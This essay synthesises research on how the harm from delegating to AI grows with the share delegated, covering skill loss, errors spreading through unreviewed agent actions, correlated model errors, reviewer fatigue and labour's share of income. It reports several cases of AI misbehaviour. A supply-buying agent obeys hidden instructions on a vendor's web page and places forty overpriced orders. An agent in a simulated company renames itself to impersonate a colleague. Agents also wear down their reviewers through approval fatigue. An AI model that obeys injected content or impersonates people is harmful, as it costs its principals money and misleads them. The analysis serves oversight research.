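Skill falls most steeply when the AI's capability, rather than the AI share, reaches about 0.85. People in the simulation choose how much to delegate, so a slightly better AI can set off the collapse without anyone deciding on a higher share. The result doesn't show how much skill people lose by delegating one more decision when the AI's capability stays the same.

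The model's equation for skill can answer that if the delegated fraction is fixed, as in the earlier calculation. In the same notation, and without a small term for relearning from nothing, it is

dθ/dt = αθ(1 − θ)(1 − p) − βθp

where α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. Skill settles where the two terms are equal, so the skill lost is

D(p) = (β/α) × p/(1 − p)

and the marginal-to-average ratio is 1/(1 − p). This curve is convex however strong the forgetting. If people forget a third as fast as they learn, they lose 11% of their skill by delegating a quarter of the tasks, 33% by delegating half, and all of it by delegating three quarters.

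Both models assume that people learn by doing and forget by not doing, but when forgetting is strong, their curves bend in opposite directions because their forgetting terms differ. In Huang and Vishnoi's equation, forgetting slows down faster than learning as skill runs low, so anyone who still practises keeps some skill. In the equation Park and colleagues use, the two slow down together, and below a certain amount of practice forgetting always outpaces learning. Only measurements of people with very little skill left could show which equation is more accurate.

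Park and colleagues also simulated rules that make people do some tasks without AI. At an AI capability of 0.9, average skill was 0.53 when people had to do 40% of their tasks alone, 0.42 at 30%, 0.31 at 20%, 0.22 at 10% and 0.16 with no rule. Reducing required practice from 40% to 30%, or from 30% to 20%, lowered average skill by about 0.11, while removing the last 10% lowered it by only 0.06 because little skill remained by then. The 92% gain in capability that they report in their summary for 20% mandatory practice is a rise from only 0.16 to 0.31.

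### How well the collapse model fits the data

The main test of the model uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international school tests, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Park and colleagues used each country's internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. With three adjustable parameters, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores. Fitting a separate straight line to each country accounts for more, 98.1%, but requires 30.

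The model fits well for its size, but this is weak evidence for a collapse. Internet adoption rose while many other things in schools changed, and Park and colleagues accept that they cannot establish causation from the data. The average score across the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that runs the tests, fell from 500 to 472, less than 6%. No country in the data had a decline anything like the simulated collapse.

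The other calibrations are weaker. For education, medicine, navigation and aviation, Park and colleagues chose the speed of forgetting that reproduced one measured decline in each field. This doesn't test the model, because a curve with one adjustable number can always pass through one point. For aviation, they also counted a test that 38% of pilots failed as a 38% loss of skill.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the threshold, which follows from their equations. They estimate AI capability by dividing AI scores on professional exams and similar tests by human scores. On that scale, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and later models reached 0.94 or more, so their model implies that AI has already passed through the dangerous region. The lack of a collapse so far doesn't refute their model, because a collapse would take time. Exam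 scores also overstate what AI can do at work.

### Students with and without AI

The education figure comes from an experiment that Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023 and reported in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 students took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without any help. Some classes practised with books and notes only. Others had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions and was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

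| Group | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No clear difference |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that the GPT Base group did poorly on the exam mainly because students had asked for solutions instead of working them out. GPT Base answered the practice problems correctly only about half the time, but its logical errors on a practice problem made no clear difference to how well the group did on the matching exam problem. If the conclusion is right, a more accurate model would not fix the poor exam results. The students who did worse on the exam also did not think they had learned less.

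The 17% is an average over four exams, each of which followed practice on that day's topic. Park and colleagues mistakenly treat it as a decline that built up over four sessions. The students with GPT Base learned less from practice than the others, which is different from forgetting a skill they already had.

Other studies also find losses. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026), 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, and about half of them could use AI for some of the problems. That half later did worse without AI and gave up more easily. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews this and other trials, and reports that the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In another trial it reviews, by Shen and Tamkin, software engineers who learned a new programming library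 with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards.

The losses may also appear outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems that AI could easily solve. According to Fan, their later scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones, which is hard to explain unless many students were using AI to answer.

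AI can build skill as well. In an experiment with 274 people, Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, found that hints written by ChatGPT improved learning compared with no help. Fan describes two larger gains:

- Contractor and Reyes gave people access to an AI assistant and found that it raised their later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain was still there a week later. It was largest among those who asked the assistant to explain concepts.
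- Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise empathic communication while an AI judged and guided their attempts. Their skill improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a very large effect for a training exercise.

In these cases the AI added to people's practice instead of replacing it, so total harm, measured as lost skill, is negative. A model in which every use of AI reduces practice cannot represent this result. A measure of delegation should not count an hour with an AI coach the same as an hour with an AI that does the homework.

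### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence from experienced professionals concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. From late 2021, the centres used an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. They turned it on some days and off others, so the same doctors worked with and without it.

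Budzyń and colleagues compared only colonoscopies done without AI, before and after clinics introduced an AI system. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

Lost skill probably doesn't explain all of the decline in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been busier and the patients may have differed in unrecorded ways. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Something other than skill could therefore have lowered detection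 both with and without the AI. In a published reply to letters about the study, the researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

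| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change in either group from before AI to after it. But the trial could have missed a moderate loss, because the 95% confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 percentage points. Both countries' results are therefore consistent with a small or moderate loss, as far as the two different measures of detection can be compared.

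The wider medical evidence is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on separate research by Okumura and colleagues, calls the results of that research reassuring.

A fall in one skill may also come with a gain in another. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths might pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next. They think this is safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails, for instance by scheduling regular work without it. Park and colleagues tested the general idea in their model with two skills. Moving the time freed by AI to the second skill raised total skill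 slightly, but only while the AI was good at the first skill and poor at the second.

### How the loss varies with the amount of help

None of these studies varies the fraction of decisions delegated finely enough to plot skill loss against it. In Poland, doctors used AI in 53% of procedures after its introduction, and detection without AI fell. In Norway, doctors used AI in every procedure during the middle phase, and detection afterwards did not clearly change. These two results can't be plotted on one curve because the patients, AI systems and measures all differed.

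The closest thing to a test with several levels of AI help is a puzzle experiment by Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. In it, 124 people put six objects in order by following logical clues. In the middle of the session, two groups could ask a simulated AI to reveal where one object belonged. One group gave up 0.1 points per request and the other 0.18, where a solved puzzle earned one point. A third group had no AI. Wu and colleagues compared each person's unaided speed, in correct objects per minute, before and after this middle part.

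| Group | Average requests for help | Gain in correct objects per minute |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 1.95 |
| Expensive help | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| Cheap help | 6.67 | 1.32 |

Each request in the first step goes with a loss of about 0.09 objects per minute, and each in the second step with about 0.10. The relationship is close to a straight line, as the short-run version of Huang and Vishnoi's model would predict whatever the long-run shape. But it could easily be curved without the data showing it, because the differences between groups were only weakly significant and 33 of the 82 people who could buy help never did. Another measure gives a different shape. On average, the group with expensive help solved the final puzzles slightly faster than the group with none, while the group with cheap help was much slower.

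The number of requests may also be the wrong measure of the dose, because two people can ask for help equally often and hand over very different amounts of thinking. Wu and colleagues found that people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. Once they accounted for that time, the number of requests no longer predicted how much people learned.

Fan makes the same point about the research as a whole. Three of the trials in that review randomly varied the kind of help people got, but none randomly varied how much of the thinking people did themselves. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that an intervention's length made no significant difference to its effect, but using AI for longer is not the same as delegating a larger share.

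A simple trial could show which way the curve bends. Researchers could have people delegate none, half or all of a set of similar tasks for several months, then test everyone without AI. Over that range as a whole, the harm would be concave if those who delegated half lost more than half as much skill as those who delegated everything, and convex if they lost less than half as much.

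## Errors that spread between unreviewed decisions

People who can still check an AI system's work may not, because checking takes time. An error that nobody catches can then spread. A wrong figure in one report may end up in the next three, or a flaw in one model may cause the same mistake in thousands of loan decisions. The harm from leaving one more decision unreviewed could therefore depend on how many others go unreviewed.

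### When to stop reviewing

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* contains a simple model of this choice. An organisation lets an AI agent take a share a of its actions without human review, and its expected cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action when almost all the others are reviewed, and β is how strongly errors spread. The model assumes that a review catches every error. Its authors present it as a concept, not an estimate, and say that nobody has measured h or β for an agent in real use.

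The harm in this formula is ha + hβa², the same kind of curve as ax + bx² in the first section, so for each unreviewed action

average harm = h(1 + βa)

marginal harm = h(1 + 2βa)

The difference, hβa, is the harm that one more unreviewed action does by making the other unreviewed actions worse. Total cost is lowest where marginal harm equals c, the cost of a review.

One of the book's cases is a low-stakes agent for which h is a third of c and the best unreviewed share is 0.78. Those two figures imply that β is about 1.28. (The book itself sets β at 1.5, which gives a best share of 0.67 if h is exactly a third of c, and 0.78 if h is 0.30c. The pattern is the same either way.)

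| Share unreviewed | Average harm | Marginal harm | Cost of a review | Total cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | h | h | 3h | 3h |
| 0.5 | 1.64h | 2.28h | 3h | 2.32h |
| 0.78 | 2h | 3h | 3h | 2.22h |
| 1 | 2.28h | 3.56h | 3h | 2.28h |

A manager who compared averages would see that unreviewed actions do 2.28h of damage each even at full autonomy, less than the 3h burden of a review, and would stop reviewing altogether. That would be a mistake, because the last actions to go unreviewed add 3.56h each, but it would raise the total burden by less than 3%, from 2.22h to 2.28h.

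The same mistake leads to a larger loss when errors spread more easily. If β is 2, average harm at full autonomy is 3h, so reviewing nothing appears to break even. The best unreviewed share is then only half, and the total loss at full autonomy is 20% higher than at that share. Higher stakes also reduce the best unreviewed share. With β at 1.5, it is 8% if h is 0.8c, and zero if h is greater than c.

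### Forty bad orders

The book illustrates the spread of errors with an agent that buys supplies for a manufacturer. A vendor's web page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before anyone looks at the monthly accounts.

The curve for the forty orders seems much steeper than the formula's. Suppose a person reviews each order with probability 1 − a, recognises the first bad one they see and stops the agent. With no review, all forty bad orders go out. If the person reviews 10% of orders, chosen at random, about nine bad ones go out on average, and if they review 50%, one does. Raising the review rate from zero to 10% therefore prevents about 31 bad orders, while raising it from 10% to 50% prevents only about eight more.

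With 90% of orders unreviewed, marginal harm here is about nine times average harm, whereas in the book's formula it can never reach twice the average. The ratio is higher here because each review also protects every later order. This holds only for errors that repeat and that a reviewer can recognise. When errors are one-off slips, a review prevents only the error in the order being reviewed, so the harm curve is a straight line.

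### Errors within a long task

An agent's early errors can also damage its own later work. Even when such errors compound, the total damage need not be convex. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a chain of agents in which each hand-over loses 3% of what remains of the user's intention. Five hand-overs lose 14.1% of the original and ten lose 26.3%. The first hand-over loses 3 percentage points and the tenth loses 2.3, because there is less left to lose.

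In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured a similar curve. They gave 19 models documents from 52 professional fields, such as accounting ledgers and sheet music. A model made an edit and then had to undo it, which should have restored the original exactly. After twenty such steps without review, the three best models had lost an average of 25% of the content. GPT 5.4 lost 20.6 percentage points in the first ten steps and 7.9 in the next ten.

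The harm to the user may follow a different curve from the damage to the text. Laban and colleagues found that the errors were sparse but severe. One wrong total can make a ledger useless even if most of its text is intact.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of convex harm. Models had to keep a running total while looking up one number per turn, which almost all of them could do perfectly at first. The researchers then replaced the record of each model's earlier answers with versions containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Errors therefore caused further errors, which is the effect β represents. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect.

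Agents often have the information they need to stop an error from spreading. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace what went wrong in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median fault entered less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

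One agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a file was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Because Wang and colleagues studied only failures, their figures don't measure how often agents catch their errors in time.

### When one model makes the same mistake everywhere

Errors can also be linked without one causing another. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loan decisions, each of which overvalues or undervalues the loan by about $1,000. If loan officers err independently, most of the errors cancel out, and the total is typically off by about $100,000. But if one model makes a tenth of the decisions and always errs in the same direction, its share alone is off by $1 million, or $2 million if it makes a fifth of them.

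In general, if one model makes a share a of N decisions and its common error has a standard deviation of s per decision, then

variance of the total common error = a²N²s²

Doubling the model's share quadruples this variance, so the marginal-to-average ratio is 2. The typical loss only doubles, though. Shared errors therefore make harm convex only if a loss twice as large is more than twice as bad. That would be true for a bank with $1.5 million in reserves, which could survive the smaller loss but not the larger one.

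Economists and computer scientists call reliance on one algorithm monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even without a disaster. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both.

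If both firms use the algorithm, the second to choose gets the next candidate on the same list, whereas a separate evaluator would have given it an independent opinion. When the algorithm is only somewhat more accurate than the evaluators, both firms may prefer it even though they hire weaker candidates on average than if neither had used it. The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, since a perfect ranking would pick the two best candidates.

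Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, asked whether the same people would get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. In their tests, decision-makers that shared training data reliably gave more uniform outcomes, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. Results for systems built on the same large general-purpose model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it.

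The harm from being turned down everywhere could be very convex in the number of lenders that share a model. Suppose ten lenders each refuse 10% of applicants. If eight share a model and two judge independently, one applicant in 1,000 is refused by all ten. This rises to one in 100 if nine share the model, and one in ten if all ten do. The last independent lender to adopt the model therefore does by far the most damage. Real lenders are less independent than this, because they all try to avoid the same bad risks.

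In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject this argument as it applies to jobs, even though Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper. If the number of vacancies is fixed, sharing an algorithm changes who ends up without work, but not how many people do. This is a strong reply for hiring, but it probably applies less to loans, because a lender can approve everyone who meets its standard.

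Hedden and Raghavan accept that using several equally good algorithms provides more information than using one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in another hiring model and also finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Using several models helps less if they all make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors in two public collections of multiple-choice answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) did the same for legal questions, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

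| Source | Models | How alike their errors were | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Garg and colleagues, Helm data | 71 | Same wrong answer 60% of the time | 33% by chance |
| Kim, Garg and colleagues, HuggingFace data | 349 | Same wrong answer 42% of the time | 13% by chance |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 in the combined vote | Same wrong answer 87% of the time | Not given |
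| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | Correlation of 0.77 | 0.1 to 0.3 among people |

The percentages count only cases in which the models being compared were wrong. Chance is a weak baseline, because many questions have one tempting wrong answer that people would choose too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares each pair of models with a better baseline, which is how often other models give matching wrong answers to the same question. The human figure for forecasts comes from earlier research, so that comparison is also rough.

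Still, the forecasts give an idea of how little a second or third model adds. If three forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging them leaves

1/3 + (2/3)r

of the original error variance. With r at 0.77, the average of the three models has only 15% less variance than one model alone. Three people with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 would achieve a reduction of 47% to 60%. The same formula applies if a society divides its delegated decisions equally among three models, provided that their common errors are as closely correlated as these forecasts.

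Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In their simulation, 20 employers each picked a model at random to rank CVs and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Part of that difference is desirable, since unsuitable applicants should rank low with every employer.

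### Reviewers with too much to check

The discussion so far has assumed that reviewers catch every error, however much work they have. Mitchell and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. Agents produce plans, tool calls and text faster than people can read them. They also ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue. Experienced programmers start to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that reviewers lose skill.

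Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) also warn against sending people too many requests in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They compare the problem to a manager's span of control, the number of workers one person can supervise well, and say researchers need to find out how many agents a human expert can oversee without too much fatigue or error.

This work gives good reasons to expect review to get worse as volume rises, but it doesn't measure how quickly. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other people's studies, many of them about automation in general. A useful experiment would plant known errors in an agent's output, vary how much of it people had to review each day, and count how many errors they caught.

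Suppose a reviewer can check 100 outputs a day well enough to catch every error, and 2% of outputs contain an error. At 100 outputs a day, no errors get through. At 200, there are four errors. A reviewer who carefully checks a random half will catch about two, while one who skims all 200 might catch only one. With skimming, adding 100 outputs introduces two more errors but lets three through, because the reviewer has less attention for the first 100.

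Poor reviews also change what share of actions it is best to leave unreviewed. In the cost model, suppose a review catches only a fraction q of errors, and a missed error does as much harm as an unreviewed one. A review is then worthwhile only if q times the marginal harm is at least the review's cost, c. In the low-stakes case, marginal harm never exceeds 3.56h and a review costs 3h, so reviewing nothing has the lowest total cost if reviewers catch less than 84% of errors.

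That policy would be the best option only because the reviews had become so poor, and average harm would still be 2.28h per action. An organisation could often do better by giving its reviewers fewer things to check. Tomašev and colleagues recommend letting routine, low-risk steps through and requiring more thought when stakes or uncertainty are high. This requires the system to identify risky steps, but each of the forty orders in the example probably looked routine.

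### Could better checking or better models flatten the curve?

AI systems can check far more output than people can, and some evidence suggests that such checking limits the spread of errors. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Their measure of how much errors multiplied was 1 for a single agent, 17.2 when several agents worked separately, and 4.4 when a central agent checked and combined the agents' work.

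The centrally checked teams did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis but 50% worse on a planning game. Once Kim, Gu and colleagues accounted for efficiency and other features of the teams, how much a team multiplied errors no longer predicted its performance. So although the study is good evidence that central checking limits the spread of errors, it does little to show that teams succeed because fewer errors spread.

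Wang and colleagues judged that independent AI checkers reading the evidence the agent had neglected were among the safeguards that could have addressed most of the failures they studied. They did not rerun the tasks with a checker to test this. Returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, often because the agent would have followed the same faulty plan again.

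A checker that shares some of the first model's errors can still be useful. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of questions, the checker is also wrong on half of those, and it approves only the answers that match its own. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, as in the Helm data, the checker approves wrong answers to 3% of all questions. If wrong answers matched only by chance, the figure would be 1.7%.

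In the cost model, removing 70% of errors in this way would reduce harm by more than 70%, because the remaining errors would have fewer others to interact with. Average harm at full autonomy would fall from 2.28h to 0.42h, and marginal harm from 3.56h to 0.53h. The ratio between them would fall from 1.56 to 1.28, so the curve would be lower and straighter. Human review at 3h would no longer be worthwhile unless the remaining errors were much worse than the ones the checker caught, which is a real possibility because they are the errors that both models make.

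Better models also help. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, it has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without a mistake. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5, when it reasoned first, could carry out more than 2,100 steps of their task in one turn, while the best Qwen and Gemma models they tested without reasoning fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

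The finding that more accurate models have more similar errors doesn't cancel this benefit. If the three forecasting models became so alike that using all three was no better than using one, an 8% drop in each model's typical error would still be enough to keep their combined error variance from rising. Large improvements in accuracy should easily outweigh the loss of diversity, at least for ordinary errors. These improvements offer less reassurance about rare failures that tests don't reveal, such as a hidden instruction fooling every model at once.

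The evidence for combining different models is weaker. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the majority did not always choose it. The vote did worse partly because weak models outvoted strong ones, so weighting the votes better might help. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a combined algorithm could in theory do at least as well as the separate ones, but they are unsure whether anyone could build it.

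A person may give a more useful second opinion than another model, even if the person is less accurate. Suppose a person's errors have 50% more variance than a model's, and the correlation between their errors is only 0.2. Averaging the two judgements would cut the model's error variance by about 25%. Averaging the model's judgement with that of a second, equally accurate model would cut it by 11% if their errors had a correlation of 0.77. The person would have to reach a judgement before seeing the model's answer, because Mitchell and colleagues report that people who see an AI system's decision first are more likely to agree with it.

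## Human bargaining power when most tasks are automated

Institutions respond to people's interests partly because they need people's work. Workers can strike, officials can stall and soldiers can refuse orders. The original version of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works in government. Governments rely largely on taxes from their citizens' work, so they gain from educating people and letting them prosper. Police and soldiers come from the population they control, and human officials use their own judgement when they apply the law. The paper points to "rentier states", which rely on oil revenue instead of taxes and tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

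If this account is right, the harm from automating one more task depends on how much it reduces the need for people. The simplest measure of that need is labour's share of income, the fraction of an economy's output that is paid to workers.

### Why the last human tasks pay so well

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model an economy as a large set of tasks. Machines do a share β of them and people do the rest. If K is the amount of capital (machines, computers and so on) and L is the amount of labour, with each spread evenly over its own tasks, then

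capital's income ÷ labour's income = (β/(1 − β))^(1 − ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

Here ρ measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. When ρ is negative, tasks are complements. For example, a factory that already makes more parts than its inspectors can check gains little from making even more. Aghion and colleagues focus on this case, in which human tasks are the "weak links" that limit output.

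Suppose, for illustration, that ρ is −1 and K/L is 100, so machines have a hundred times the capacity of the workforce. When machines do 90% of tasks, β/(1 − β) is 9, so capital earns 9²/100, or 81%, as much as labour, and labour's share is 1/1.81, or 55%.

The harm here is the share of income that labour has lost. Differentiating it gives

marginal ÷ average = (1 − ρ) × labour's share ÷ (1 − β)

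The table also shows pay per worker, assuming that the amount of capital stays fixed.

| Tasks automated | Labour's share of income | Loss from one more point of automation | Marginal ÷ average | Pay per worker (1 with no automation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.08 points | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 86% | 1.5 points | 8.6 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 55% | 5.5 points | 11.0 | 30.5 |
| 95% | 22% | 7.2 points | 8.7 | 18.8 |
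| 99% | 1% | 2.0 points | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Labour's share falls by an average of half a percentage point for each of the first 90 percentage points of automation. The next point reduces it by about eleven times as much. The decline is steepest when machines do about 94% of tasks, then slows because little of labour's share remains.

Human work keeps its value for so long because it stays scarce. One unit of labour here is the amount each task would get if the workforce were spread evenly over all tasks. At 90% automation, each automated task gets 111 units of machine capacity and each human task gets only 10 units of labour, so an extra worker adds a lot to output. As automation continues, people crowd into the few tasks left. At 99%, each automated task gets 101 units of machine capacity and each human task gets 100 units of labour, so human work is hardly scarcer than machine work and earns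 hardly more.

Pay peaks at almost exactly 90% automation, where workers earn thirty times as much as they would with no automation. Until then, they have good reason to welcome each increase in automation, even though their share of income falls by nearly half by the time pay peaks. Nottingham notes in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that firms have an incentive to keep automating human work as long as wages are significant.

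### How the curve changes if tasks substitute easily

The shape of the curve depends heavily on ρ. If ρ is zero, labour's share is 1 − β, and each automated task lowers it by the same amount. If ρ is positive, people can easily replace the output of human tasks with machine output, so cheap machine output shifts income away from workers almost as soon as automation begins. K/L is 100 throughout the table.

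| Tasks automated | Labour's share, ρ = −1 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 99% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% | 90% | 23% |
| 50% | 99% | 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 55% | 10% | 3% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

With ρ at 0.5, labour loses half of its income share when the first 1% of tasks are automated and the other half over the next 98%. In this case, the harm is concave over most of the range. Labour's share is the same in all three cases once 99% of tasks are automated, so ρ affects when labour loses its share much more than how much it eventually loses.

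The evidence suggests that tasks are complements. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, 1/(1 − ρ), at 0.3, compared with 0.5 in the example with ρ at −1. They base their figure on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital, most of which give values between 0.3 and 0.7. They also note that computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since around 2000 despite the enormous growth in computing power, as the model predicts if tasks are complements. With an elasticity of 0.3 and K/L still at 100, labour would lose its share of income later and more suddenly than in the earlier example, keeping 97% at 90% automation and 72% at 95%, but only 1% at 99%.

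Better AI doesn't necessarily make tasks easier to substitute for one another. In this model, an AI system that learns to do an accountant's work raises β but leaves ρ unchanged. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. Someone who expects AI to do every task soon can accept a low elasticity of substitution and still expect labour's share to collapse.

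Jones and Tonetti also estimate how far automation of all kinds has gone in American private business:

| Year | Tasks automated | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 35% |
| 1975 | 55% | 33% |
| 2000 | 72% | 33% |
| 2023 | 81% | 42% |

From 1950 to 2000, firms automated another 39% of tasks and labour's share rose slightly. From 2000 to 2023, they automated another 9% and labour's share fell by 9 percentage points. This fall could be the start of the bend, but the evidence is weak because many other things affect labour's share, and because Jones and Tonetti estimated the automated shares by asking ChatGPT to research lists of tasks, a step they call heroic.

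### Will people run out of tasks?

The tables hold capital fixed, but automation usually comes with more investment. When tasks are complements, extra capital makes human work scarcer again. At 90% automation, for example, increasing K/L from 100 to 1,000 raises labour's share of income from 55% to 92.5%. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The share of tasks automated approaches 100%, yet labour keeps about two thirds of income because capital grows fast enough to keep human work scarce.

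Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine when automation ends badly for workers. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do every task a person can. They rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs, and assume that machines can handle ever more complex tasks. Some tasks always remain for people if there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, but if there is a limit, machines can eventually do them all.

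| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks each year, without end | Grow roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

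Wages collapse once the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), because human work is then no longer scarcer than machine work. With K/L at 100, this threshold is 99.0%, whatever the elasticity. Beyond it, some people return to tasks that machines can also do, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital. Labour's share of income then stays at about 1% instead of falling to zero, as long as K/L doesn't change.

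Even if there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, wages can still collapse. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, this happens if firms automate more than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, because investment can't keep up. Wages also collapse eventually if production depends on something in fixed supply, such as minerals, because this slows the growth of capital. Societies could, however, reserve some jobs for people, such as judging and the priesthood. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything, though output would be lower.

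*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes bottleneck tasks, which the economy can't grow without, from supplementary tasks, which it can. If AGI can do all valuable work and computing power keeps expanding, firms automate every bottleneck task. Some supplementary work may remain for people, but their pay can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. Labour's share of income then approaches zero, even though total wages are at least as high as before AGI. People could be comfortable and still have almost no economic bargaining power.

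Two other papers suggest bottlenecks that might stay human. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that if computing power is limited, a very high cost of automating physical work can be enough to keep people employed. If computing power grows without limit, people stay employed only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any cost. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last bottleneck is checking AI's work, which would limit growth even if AI did 99% of everything else. This would give people bargaining power only if firms insisted on human checks. The paper warns that firms may instead expand unchecked AI work, leaving others to bear the hidden damage.

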